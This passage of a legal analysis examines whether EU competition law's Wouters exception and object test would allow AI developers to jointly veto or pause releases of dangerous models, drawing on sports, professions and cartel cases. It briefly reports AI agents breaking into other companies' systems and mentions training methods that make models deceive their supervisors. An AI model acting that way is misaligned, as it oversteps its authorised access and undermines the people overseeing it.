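The last condition, proportionality in the strict sense, has attracted less attention, partly because a rule that goes further than necessary fails before reaching it. In ROGON, the Court said that whether a rule meets this condition depends on the nature of the objective. A more important objective can presumably justify a more serious restriction.

The Court gives the elimination of all competition as the main example of a disproportionate effect. The words "in particular" imply that a rule can also fail when some competition survives, but do not specify how much must survive. The wording of Article 101(3) is stricter, since it rules out an exemption if the parties could eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. A rule that closed one segment of a market might therefore pass this part of the Wouters test but not qualify for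 an exemption.

### One safety check for the railway

A British case about railway suppliers is closer to an AI release consortium than the football cases are, because it concerned a single mandatory gatekeeper that the defendant justified on safety grounds. It also went to a full trial, so the judges could examine the evidence. At the time, UK competition law had to be applied consistently with EU law.

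Network Rail owns and operates most of Britain's mainline railway. It required firms that sponsor trackside workers or operate machinery on the track to pass RISQS, a vetting scheme run by the Rail Safety and Standards Board, a non-profit industry body. The requirement for sponsors alone covered about 1,500 potential suppliers and 175,000 workers, and it applied even when they were working for someone other than Network Rail. Achilles, a company that vets suppliers in several industries, operated RISQS until 2018. It wanted to offer a competing scheme, but Network Rail would not recognise one.

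In *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019), the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that the requirement did not restrict competition by object but did have restrictive effects, because it reserved a significant part of the demand for vetting to one scheme. Network Rail therefore had to show that a single scheme was necessary for, and proportionate to, its health and safety goals.

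The Tribunal devoted 30 pages to this question and was not persuaded. *Network Rail Infrastructure v Achilles Information* (Court of Appeal, 2020) recounts the Tribunal's finding that other providers could serve the same safety purposes if they worked to the same standards under effective monitoring. They could link their computer systems to those of RISQS or give Network Rail free access to their data. Fieldfisher, the law firm that acted for Achilles, says that Network Rail's argument suffered because its letters before the case had not mentioned safety, and that some of its witnesses seemed not to know how RISQS worked. This is the winning side's account, but it shows why an association should record its safety reasons when it adopts a rule.

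Network Rail appealed on six grounds but did not challenge the finding on safety. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in March 2020.

The Tribunal applied the stricter test for commercial ancillary restraints rather than the *Wouters* exception, and asked whether the safety purposes would be impossible to achieve without the requirement. Network Rail would probably have lost under *Wouters* too, because the Tribunal had identified a less restrictive system that could achieve the same purposes. The choice of test would matter if competing schemes made the railway somewhat less safe. Requiring a single scheme could then fail the stricter test, because the safety goal might still be possible without it, but count as necessary under *Wouters*, because a milder measure would not be as effective.

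The Tribunal ordered Network Rail to accept vetting by other schemes if it was equivalent to RISQS vetting, but allowed it to set reasonable and proportionate conditions if safety objectively required them. Network Rail could also still require RISQS for firms that contracted with it directly, provided it did not make them impose the scheme on their subcontractors.

### What the failures have in common

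In most of these failures, the rule did not directly address the risk said to justify it. Italy controlled haulage prices, although the danger came from tired drivers and unsafe vehicles. The Portuguese accountants and Network Rail controlled who could provide a service, although the concern was its quality. FIFA limited when competing agents could approach a player, but left the player's own agent free to press him for a renewal at any time. When a court could identify a rule that addressed the risk directly, it was hard to argue that the restriction on competition was necessary.

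The rules that have fared better act on the source of the problem. The Dutch Bar believed that a lawyer could not keep a client's secrets in a partnership with an auditor, so it banned such partnerships. FIFA's limits on representing several parties prevent an agent from taking on clients with opposing interests.

Self-interest only partly explains why rules failed. The haulage minimum helped hauliers, the training rule helped the accountants' association and the approach rule helped established agents, but Network Rail lost even though it gained no commercial benefit or competitive advantage from RISQS. A court may be more suspicious of a body that profits from its own rule, but a body with nothing to gain must also prove that nothing milder would work as well.

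## Who may rely on the exception

The two bodies that won the founding cases, the Dutch Bar and the International Olympic Committee, already made rules for a whole profession or sport. An AI release consortium would have no such role when it started. If the exception is open only to established regulators, the consortium could not use it, however dangerous the models it held back. In 2026 the Court of Justice rejected several proposed limits on who may rely on the exception, but it did not say whether competing firms can do so on their own.

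### The narrow view

In *ROGON*, the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts that Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought the exception had so far covered only two kinds of rules. The first were rules that professional bodies had made under a regulatory power that the law expressly gave them. The second were rules that the International Olympic Committee and sports federations had made to organise their sport and its competitions, as part of governing their internal relations.

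There are two reasons to stop there. If a statute gives a bar council its task, a legislature has already decided that the profession needs rules. Van Rompuy reports that some scholars would confine the exception to objectives with a basis in public law for this reason, which they call "input legitimacy". A sports federation usually has no statutory basis, but its members chose to join and can take part in its decisions. Neither reason gives much support to a federation's rules for businesses that never joined. The German court therefore doubted that the autonomy of sport could justify such rules. It noted that some commentators would exclude rules on outsiders in neighbouring markets, while others would accept rules with any material link to the proper conduct of a competition.

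The narrow view also drew support from paragraph 183 of *Superleague*, where the Court referred to rules of "an association such as a professional association or a sporting association". Van Rompuy thinks this wording could exclude agreements on sustainability standards from the exception, and that limiting it to professional rule-making is justified. He argues that rules for a profession resemble legislation, so a court can compare their ends and means fairly intuitively, whereas the costs and benefits of a sustainability agreement are harder to evaluate.

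This argument is not very strong. The words "such as" normally introduce examples, and the costs of professional rules are also hard to measure. In *Wouters*, nobody calculated what clients lost because they could not hire a lawyer and an accountant from the same firm.

### Agents who never joined the federation

The German football federation's rules on agents took effect on 1 April 2015. Clubs in the top two divisions must follow the rules as members of the German Football League, and players accept them in their licence agreements. Agents are not members of the federation, but they must register with it, which requires signing a declaration that they submit to the rules of FIFA, the federation and the league, and to the federation's jurisdiction. An agent can refuse to sign, but one who makes a living from German football has little choice.

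The rules also stop an agent who brings a player to a club from taking a share of the fee the club receives when it later sells him. An agent with such a share would profit from another transfer whether or not it suited the player.

A German agency, its founder and an Austrian agency sued the federation in Frankfurt and won in part. The appeal court ordered the federation to stop making registration conditional on submission to the football bodies' rules. It also prohibited restrictions on clubs' freedom to pay agents a percentage of later transfer fees. Both sides appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which was inclined to find a restriction of competition because the rules, although addressed to clubs and players, limited the clubs' freedom as customers of the agents.

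The Court of Justice examined the conditions of the exception and found that none of them ruled out regulations that affect outsiders. Such regulations do not necessarily have an anticompetitive object. They can pursue a public objective, there may be no milder way to achieve it, and they do not automatically eliminate all competition among the outsiders.

The Court added that a federation may have to regulate the whole "ecosystem" around its sport. Clubs, players, federations and agents must cooperate to some extent, because they all lose if matches become unattractive. For example, a federation can hardly stop people from pushing 16-year-olds into transfers without also regulating the agents who might profit from those transfers.

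The Court cited professional bodies' minimum fees as a precedent, since these affect clients who do not belong to those bodies. The bar rule in *Wouters* would have served equally well. Wolters Kluwer's *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements*, an article about the Advocate General's opinions in the 2026 cases, notes that this rule affected accountants, who were not members of the Bar. *ROGON* therefore confirms what *Wouters* already implied, that the exception can cover rules affecting non-members.

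The outsiders in *ROGON* were agents who did business with the federation's members, and the federation regulated them mainly by setting the terms on which its members could use them. An AI release consortium could similarly require its members to rent computing power only from data centres with adequate security, even if the data-centre companies were not members. The judgment gives less support to measures against a rival developer that refuses to join and has no dealings with the members.

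A week later, in *RRC Sports*, the Court applied the exception to FIFA's rules on agents. According to White & Case, it held that FIFA could pursue legitimate objectives even though no public authority had instructed it to regulate in the public interest. Macfarlanes add that the rules did not have to concern the running of competitions. Both parts of the narrow view are therefore wrong, at least in sport. To rely on the exception, a federation does not need a legal mandate, and its rules can extend beyond its own members and matches.

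The English tribunal that found against the cap on agents' fees in 2023 had taken a stricter approach. Slaughter and May's *Stretching the pitch* (2026) explains that the tribunal held that the Football Association's rules fell outside the exception altogether because they were "purely economic" measures with no genuine connection to fairness on the pitch. Part of this reasoning still holds, because the Court of Justice also excludes purely economic objectives. But under *RRC Sports* a rule that protects inexperienced players from dishonest agents can qualify even if it has no effect on the fairness of a match.

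### Limits that the Court did not adopt

Before the judgments, Advocate General Emiliou proposed several limits to prevent self-governing bodies from abusing the exception. The Wolters Kluwer article sets them out and criticises some.

He would have required public authorities either to have given the body its task or to have acknowledged and accepted its self-regulation, though he added that "simple tolerance" could show acceptance. The article objects that this requirement means nothing if a government can satisfy it by staying silent. It still sees some value in the requirement, since a real act of recognition would show that a Member State wants to protect the public good in question.

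The Advocate General would also have confined a body to rules closely related to its core activity. On this view, FIFA may protect young athletes but perhaps not the environment, because public authorities should decide how to balance one public interest against another. The article disagrees, suggesting that the International Skating Union could refuse to allow skating events in Qatar because cooling a rink in the desert harms the environment. It argues more generally that a state that lets a body regulate itself cannot also claim that only the state may define the public interest. That goes a little too far, since a state can let a skating federation regulate its sport, for example, and still keep decisions about energy policy for itself.

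He also proposed that a body should be allowed to regulate outsiders' services only if these had a "direct and significant influence" on its core activities, and that it should make its rules transparently. The more genuinely outsiders took part in the process, the more readily a court could find the rules necessary and proportionate.

The Court of Justice cited the Advocate General's opinion in *ROGON* on the football ecosystem and on grouping provisions, but its formal answer contains none of these limits. It requires only that Article 101 applies to the rules and that they meet the usual conditions of the exception. National courts should therefore not treat his proposals as additional conditions, though they can still consider some of the same facts when they assess necessity. For instance, a consortium that never consulted the start-ups affected by its rules might struggle to show that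 it had looked seriously for a less restrictive measure.

### Bodies that act as public authorities

A body with a full public mandate does not need the exception, because Article 101 does not apply to its rules. Under paragraphs 29 to 31 of *ROGON*, Article 101 does not apply if the body exercises powers typical of a public authority, or if it uses a rule-making power that a Member State has expressly conferred on it, in the general interest and under that state's effective control.

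An association of lift engineers would have a good case that it acts for the state if a statute instructed it to write inspection standards, listed the safety criteria it must follow and let a minister reject the result. It would not have a good case if the minister merely knew about the standards and had never objected.

A body's status depends on what it is doing. The engineers' association might act as a public authority when it writes inspection standards and as an association of undertakings when it recommends prices. A Member State must also ensure that the body does not use its powers to encourage firms to restrict competition voluntarily. But binding rules that the body makes as a public authority remain outside competition law.

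A body can rely on the exception without a legal mandate, contrary to an assumption behind the narrow view. The German court had pointed to the legal basis of professional rules as a reason for the exception to cover them. The Court of Justice answered that a sufficient delegation of public power takes rules outside Article 101 altogether, so a body with a complete mandate does not need the exception. The exception matters to bodies with a partial mandate, like the Dutch Bar, whose statute set no specific public-interest criteria, and to bodies with no mandate, like FIFA.

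An AI release consortium founded by a contract between its members would not be a public authority. The Court referred only to powers conferred by a Member State, which leaves open what effect an EU instrument, such as a code of practice, would have.

### A pact between clubs

The German federation and FIFA had made formal rules, but the Portuguese clubs in *Tondela* had only their no-hire pact. The Portuguese Competition Authority and the European Commission argued that the exception covers only rules that count as decisions by an association of undertakings. The 2025 Wolters Kluwer article had also stated this as the law.

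The Court of Justice rejected that position in paragraph 95, holding that the exception can apply to any conduct by which an association of undertakings and its members coordinate among themselves, "irrespective of what form that coordination may take". The Portuguese pact, which the clubs had made with the league's endorsement, could therefore qualify for the exception.

Paragraphs 70 and 71 are less favourable to the clubs. In them, the Court refused to equate the pact, which the clubs had made themselves, with rules that a sports association makes under its statutes while carrying out a mission that public authorities have given it or recognised.

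These passages are consistent because they concern different questions. In paragraphs 70 and 71, the Court considered whether the pact restricted competition by object, and in paragraph 95, whether the exception could apply if it did not. The clubs may therefore rely on the exception, but they must first pass the object test without the advantage of being a regulator.

The league's part in the pact was important to this result. The league is a private non-profit association that regulates professional football under powers delegated by the Portuguese Football Federation. The Portuguese court still has to verify whether the league endorsed the pact, but it will probably find that the league did, since the court's questions described the clubs as acting "in collusion with" the league.

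### Competing firms without an association

If the Portuguese court found instead that the league's president had only listened to the clubs, it would face the question of whether competing firms can rely on the exception when no association takes part. No judgment of the Court of Justice has settled that question.

The Court's general statements suggest that they can. In both *Tondela* and *ROGON*, it began from the principle that not every *agreement between undertakings* that limits their freedom is prohibited, and in *ROGON* it extended this to concerted practices. When it restated the test from paragraph 183 of *Superleague*, it left out the reference to professional and sporting associations. The General Court's decision in *Lupin* gives weak support to the same view. According to Van Rompuy, the court refused the exception because of the patent settlement's aim, not because of who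 made it.

Other passages suggest that the exception requires an association's involvement. Paragraph 95 of *Tondela* describes coordination between an association and its members, and the formal ruling covers clubs that acted "in collaboration with the national sporting association concerned". If any group of firms could rely on the exception, the Court could have said so more simply. But it was answering questions about a pact in which the league had apparently taken part, so its wording may just reflect the facts. An association was involved in both cases, which also makes the Court's general statements weaker evidence that firms can rely on the exception without one.

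The reason for giving so much weight to the presence of an association is not obvious. A bar council or a football league has procedures, keeps records and must operate under its own rules for years, all of which a court can examine. But competition law defines associations of undertakings broadly, and a few companies could quickly form one. If a new association is enough, the requirement will exclude only firms that were not advised to form one. Otherwise, courts will need another way to identify a genuine regulator, and the Advocate General's idea of public recognition would be an obvious starting point.

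The riskiest form of cooperation for AI developers would be a joint statement by five chief executives that none of them will release a certain kind of model. A standing body with members, published criteria and recorded decisions would fit the wording of paragraph 95, although its opponents could still argue that it was just a cartel with a formal structure.

### Beyond the professions and sport

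The range of sectors the exception covers is also unsettled. Van Rompuy counts only six Court of Justice judgments on it before December 2023. Most of those cases concerned professions such as lawyers, accountants and geologists. The main case outside the professions and sport was *API*, about minimum costs for road haulage in Italy, but legislation had made those costs binding and the safety defence failed. In *ROGON* the Court said the exception may apply in "other sectors of activity", but its examples were again geologists and lawyers.

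Competition authorities have discussed the question mostly in connection with sustainability. An example would be an agreement among the leading paint makers to stop using a toxic solvent, which would make paint more expensive but reduce river pollution. Van Rompuy reports that the Dutch competition authority did not rule out the exception for such agreements in its draft guidelines, but found the doctrine "still insufficiently clear". The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors mention the exception only in a footnote, which plays down its importance without ruling it out.

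The Court did not make interdependence between businesses a condition of the exception in *ROGON*. It stressed that football clubs need opponents to sell matches, but only to explain why a federation may need to regulate agents. Dutch law firms do not need one another in that way, and the Court still upheld their Bar's rule in *Wouters*. This weakens the argument that the exception should not extend to paint makers or AI developers because they can trade without one another.

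The conditions that the Court of Justice listed in *ROGON* mention no particular industry, apart from references to a sports federation that came from the question referred to it. A national court could therefore apply them to paint makers or AI developers without contradicting any of the Court's judgments. But it would be the first to rely on them so far from the professions and sport, and would have good reason to refer the question to the Court.

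## Would a joint release veto be a restriction by object?

A release veto looks like a restriction by object, which would make the Wouters exception unavailable. But joint control of releases ranges from comparing test results to halting development altogether. Sharing safety findings and publishing an optional test should not count as restrictions by object, while a vote among competitors on releases or a joint pause probably would. A binding promise not to release a model that fails an agreed test is the hardest design to classify.

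### Why no firm wants to hold back alone

Suppose two developers each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If only one withholds its model, the novice can use the other, and the careful firm has lost customers for little gain in safety. If both withhold, the danger falls. Each firm may prefer that outcome and still release its model, because it cannot count on the other to withhold too. This problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading labs in July 2026.

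A firm can still act alone. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training that summer after its agents broke into other companies' systems. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. He also recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to halt training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

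### The statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four American developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic began with a 3,800-word essay. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei hoped the labs would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

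Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* contains no leaked documents. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", but does not accuse them of inventing their safety concerns (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

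Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the developers asked both Congress and the regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

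The EU has sent mixed signals. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU would convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). The EU's antitrust chief, however, said that competition in AI mitigates risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). This view has some merit, because customers can leave an unsafe supplier only if they have another to go to. An enforcer who holds it will see a pact among the leading labs as the loss of a safeguard.

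The September statements alone would make a weak case under Article 101. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice refused to treat producers' public price announcements as unlawful coordination in themselves, because an announcement to customers did not make a producer more certain of what its rivals would do. A chief executive who publicly asks rivals to slow down, and gets their public assent the same day, comes closer to coordination. But the four men named no model, date or limit, and Berkowitz wondered whether they would ever agree on what "slow" means. An investigator would probably be more interested in the weeks of private work between three of the labs.

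### Why Article 101 applies to American firms

In an earlier *Wood Pulp* judgment, from 1988, the Court held that Article 101 applied to Finnish, American and Canadian producers that had coordinated their prices outside the Community, because they had implemented the coordination by selling at those prices to customers inside the Community. This test is hard to apply to a pact to withhold a model, because its members would not be selling the model.

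In *Intel* (2017), the American chip maker had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay and cancel notebooks that used a competitor's chips. The Court accepted that EU competition law applies where conduct will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU, and that probable effects are enough. The case concerned abuse of dominance, but the Court's reasoning also covers Article 101. Keeping a leading model from European customers would very likely meet this test, wherever the developers signed their agreement.

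A consortium might escape Article 101 by leaving European releases out of its veto, but dangerous models would then reach the public through Europe. The veto might still be challenged in other markets. Hua and Belfield point out that other authorities often follow the EU's lead, as South Korea did in 2005 after the Commission's decision against Microsoft.

### Five designs for a consortium

An AI release consortium could take at least five forms. They run from the loosest to the most restrictive.

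1. Shared findings: members tell one another what their safety tests reveal, and each decides alone whether to release its model.
2. Optional test: the consortium publishes a common safety test, which members may use or ignore.
3. Binding promise: members promise not to release a model that fails the common test.
4. Blocking vote: members vote on one another's releases, and a member that defies the vote pays a penalty.
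5. Joint pause: members stop developing or releasing all models above an agreed level of capability until they decide together to resume.

The best-known proposal combines several of these. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on that model and on similar ones. The other developers are notified and stop work on similar models too. All resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme is stricter than design 3 because one firm's failure holds up other firms' models.

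### Sharing findings and publishing a test

Developers already share some findings. Felstead recounts that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Six companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Under such arrangements each firm still decides for itself what to release, so a court needs to classify only the exchange of information.

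An exchange of information can be a restriction by object on its own. *Banco BPN/BIC Português* (2024) concerned Portuguese banks that had told one another what margins they intended to charge on loans. The Court of Justice held that competitors may infringe Article 101 by object if they exchange confidential information about their future conduct on something they compete over. A firm would be sharing such information if it told rivals that its next model had failed its tests and would be three months late, but not if it told them that a certain training method makes models deceive their supervisors.

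Sharing a serious finding about an unreleased model is risky because the finding often implies a delay. A consortium could reduce the risk by describing the weakness without naming the firm or the model, and by sending the report only to safety staff. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their exercise to models already on the market.

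An optional test is a technical standard. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally not restrict competition if any firm can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone has access to the result on fair terms. A published safety test can meet all these conditions. The risk is a private understanding that every member will treat the test as compulsory, which would turn design 2 into design 3.

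Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of such cooperation, including information exchange and standard-setting, and concluded that they should avoid serious competition problems if carefully structured. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a US waiver suggests. This optimism seems justified for designs 1 and 2, but both leave each firm free to release a dangerous model, so they do little about the dilemma that made the developers want to cooperate.

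### Two precedents: beef and diesel

Article 101(1) mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Two cases show what these words can cover, and in both the parties had an explanation other than greed.

The first is *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), usually known as BIDS. Irish beef processors had far more capacity than they needed. After a McKinsey study recommended cutting it, the ten main processors formed a company to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity within a year. Firms that stayed would compensate those that closed their plants by paying a levy of €2 on each animal they slaughtered, rising to €11 on each animal above their usual share. The firms that left promised to stay out of Irish beef processing for two years and not to use their sites for it for five.

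The processors said they wanted to rescue an industry in crisis and that the remaining firms could produce as much as they liked. The Court of Justice still found an anticompetitive object. The plan replaced competition with a joint decision about who would leave the market, and the higher levy discouraged the others from growing. The Court added that an agreement can have such an object even if it also pursues legitimate objectives. The processors could raise those objectives only under what is now the Article 101(3) exemption.

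In July 2021, the Commission applied the words "technical development" to an agreement between Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, which neutralises harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the manufacturers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should cover between refills. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

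The Commission classified this as a restriction by object and fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first cartel the Commission had found that was based only on limiting technical development, without any agreement on prices or market shares. The companies settled, so no EU court has reviewed the reasoning. The Commission also told them that they could safely cooperate in some ways, such as standardising the filler neck for the AdBlue tank and discussing quality standards for the fluid.

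It would be risky for AI developers to assume that the car decision applies only to technology that everyone wants more of. The decision condemned firms for holding back a benefit to the public, whereas the consortium would hold back a danger. That difference may not help the developers, because a court classifies an agreement by what it does to competition. The car makers stopped competing over how clean a car could be, and developers who paused together would stop competing over how capable a model could be.

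### A binding promise: the case against a finding of object

Of the designs that bind the members, Design 3 has the best chance of avoiding a finding that it restricts competition by object. Its defenders can first argue that a binding promise sets a safety condition and does not limit volume, whereas the Irish processors decided how much capacity should survive. A member can release as many models as it likes, at any price, as soon as they pass. A developer whose model fails can repair it and test it again, but the Irish plan closed abattoirs permanently.

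The Commission's approach to product standards lends this some support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes a soft safe harbour for sustainability standards in the Commission's 2023 guidelines. Under certain conditions, competitors may bind themselves to such a standard without restricting competition. The paper notes that the Commission has written no equivalent for other subjects, so the developers cannot rely on this one directly. Still, it would be hard to explain why a binding standard against models that help make pathogens is a cartel by its nature if one for recyclable packaging is not.

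Defenders can also argue that firms compete on safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter", since a company that falls short can suffer commercially. A common test sets a minimum and leaves every member free to do better. The car makers, by contrast, agreed in effect not to do better than the legal minimum.

This argument also supports the other side. Without the pact, a careful developer could win over a hospital or a bank by refusing to sell what its rivals sell, but it loses part of that advantage if every member offers the same assurance. Publishing the results of the common test may still improve competition if customers cannot otherwise tell a safe model from a dangerous one. But customers can compare those results without any promise to withhold the models that fail, so the point supports design 2 better than design 3.

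The most ambitious argument is that a catastrophe caused by one model could lead governments to ban the whole class of products, leaving no competition to protect. Safety would then be an aim that favours competition rather than one that is neutral for it. The Portuguese clubs succeeded with a similar argument in *Tondela* by pointing to an unfinished season. The comparison is strained, because the clubs faced an immediate problem in a competition already under way, while the developers would be predicting both an accident and the political response to it. The Irish processors also said that their industry was in danger, and the Court did not let that affect the object of their agreement.

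### A binding promise: the case for a finding of object

An authority would answer that safety is a neutral aim under *Tondela*, so it cannot count against a finding of restriction by object. Apart from that aim, the veto is a promise between competitors to keep off the market products that some of them would otherwise have sold.

Felstead finds the same obstacle in US law. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts condemn some agreements automatically and apply the rule of reason to the rest. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because most of the people at risk are not their customers,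 but he does not assume that it would be.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of American antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the rollout of AI need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One objected that if courts weighed safety against lost competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". An EU court might share both concerns, and the second is directly relevant to whether a test serves its stated purpose.

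The case for finding a restriction by object is strong if the test for release is vague, but weaker if it is precise. The authority still has to show that the agreement's content and context reveal enough harm to competition. Suppose the test is whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen, independent evaluators apply it, and a repaired model can be retested within days. The agreement would then keep few products off the market and give no member much influence over another, so a court should examine the agreement's effects. If the test is instead whether society is "ready" for a model, the members can delay almost any release, and the agreement starts to resemble a joint decision about output.

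The developers could try to avoid an agreement by signing separate contracts with a single auditor. Alaga and Schuett include this version in their scheme. Felstead considers it more defensible in the United States than a direct agreement, although one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output. In the EU, separate contracts would probably change little. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have coordinated with one another unless they distanced themselves from it. The auditor would also risk a fine. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in industries where it did not trade.

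### A vote among competitors

Under design 4, the members decide case by case whether a competitor may launch its product. FIFA and UEFA had the same power over the Super League, and in the 2023 rulings the Court treated it as a restriction by object because no clear criteria or procedures limited it. A members' vote is worse in one respect, because in a consortium of five, four competitors could each gain customers from the fifth member's delay, whereas UEFA was a single organiser facing one rival. An outsider could rarely tell whether the members had voted no for good reasons or to gain customers.

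The penalties make the problem worse. They make a negative vote effective, but they also show that the members expected someone to want to release a model that the others had blocked. Felstead similarly argues that the features that would make any pause work, namely commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, are also the best evidence that the parties had an agreement.

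*Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013) suggests that the members could not defend the veto by saying they block only models that are too dangerous to be lawful. Three Slovak banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech firm that competed with them in currency exchange, and one of them argued that Akcenta was operating without the necessary licence. The Court of Justice considered this irrelevant to whether the banks had infringed Article 101. Public authorities enforce the rules on who may trade, and the banks could have complained to them.

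A consortium could fix design 4 by adopting published criteria, strict deadlines, an independent panel and effective review by a court in the EU. But little of the members' vote would then remain, because the panel would apply a test they had agreed in advance, which is design 3. If the members could still overrule the panel by majority, the agreement would keep the feature most likely to make it a restriction by object.

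Excluding firms from the process would increase the risk. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September that a few commercially aligned companies in one country should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". If the consortium also pressed cloud providers not to serve developers that refused to join, a court could treat that as a boycott, regardless of how it judged the vote.

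### A joint pause

Design 5 is the easiest to classify. The members would agree to stop producing and developing the products on which they compete most fiercely, and Article 101(1) names limits on production and on technical development. Design 3 is helped by its dependence on a particular model being dangerous. The pause has no such condition, so a developer that had solved the safety problem would still have to wait for the others.

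Describing pacing, Altman wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A firm may hold that view and act on it alone. But an agreement between competitors to slow progress in this way would come close to a definition of what Article 101 prohibits. The subscribers in *Buist* likewise complain of slower progress than competition would produce.

Felstead reaches a similar conclusion for the United States. He thinks a formal agreement to pause risks automatic condemnation as an output restriction, although he regards a coordinated pause as perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. He mentions *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football, as a possible way to avoid this. The Supreme Court declined to condemn limits on output automatically in that case because the product could not exist without some cooperation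 between rivals. This is close to the European reasoning about sport, but it does not help AI developers, because they can make models without one another.

Context might still keep a narrow pause from being a restriction by object, as the pandemic might for the clubs' pact in *Tondela*. If a newly discovered flaw let attackers take over every leading model, the developers might agree to suspend releases for two weeks while they fixed it. Few customers would have bought the models in that period anyway, so the agreement would suppress little competition. An open-ended pause on models above a fixed level of capability has no such limit, and the members would decide among themselves when to end it.

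Some commitments to stop are harder to classify. OpenAI's charter contains an "Assist Clause", which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead explains that a company can decide alone to stop competing, but helping another project normally requires that project's consent, which creates an agreement. Hua and Belfield accept that such a clause could in effect require a company to shut down, and think that extreme risks can justify this. However, they wrote in 2021, two years before the Court held that the Wouters exception does not cover restrictions by object.

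## Could a consortium that passes the object test justify its restrictions?

If a court finds that a consortium's veto restricts competition only by effect, the consortium can rely on the Wouters exception. That finding is most likely for a binding promise not to release models that fail a common test (design 3), and possible for a vote on each release (design 4) if published criteria leave the members little choice. The consortium must still prove every condition of the exception. It will have less trouble justifying its aim than proving that a veto keeps dangerous abilities from the public and that no milder measure would work as well.

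### May private firms pursue this objective?

The Court of Justice accepted in *Tondela* that keeping a football season regular is a public objective, so preventing deaths from an engineered disease is surely one too. The EU legislature has also recognised the danger. Felstead points to Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires evaluation, mitigation and reporting from developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

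No public authority would have asked the consortium to take on this task, but FIFA had no mandate either when the Court accepted its aims in *RRC Sports*. The developers may therefore choose the objective themselves, though a court will still check whether it is a cover for economic goals.

Developers have economic reasons to slow down. Training a new model is expensive, and when releases slow down, each model earns money for longer before a better one replaces it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". If internal documents showed that the members wanted a veto to protect their margins, citing safety in a press release would not justify the veto.

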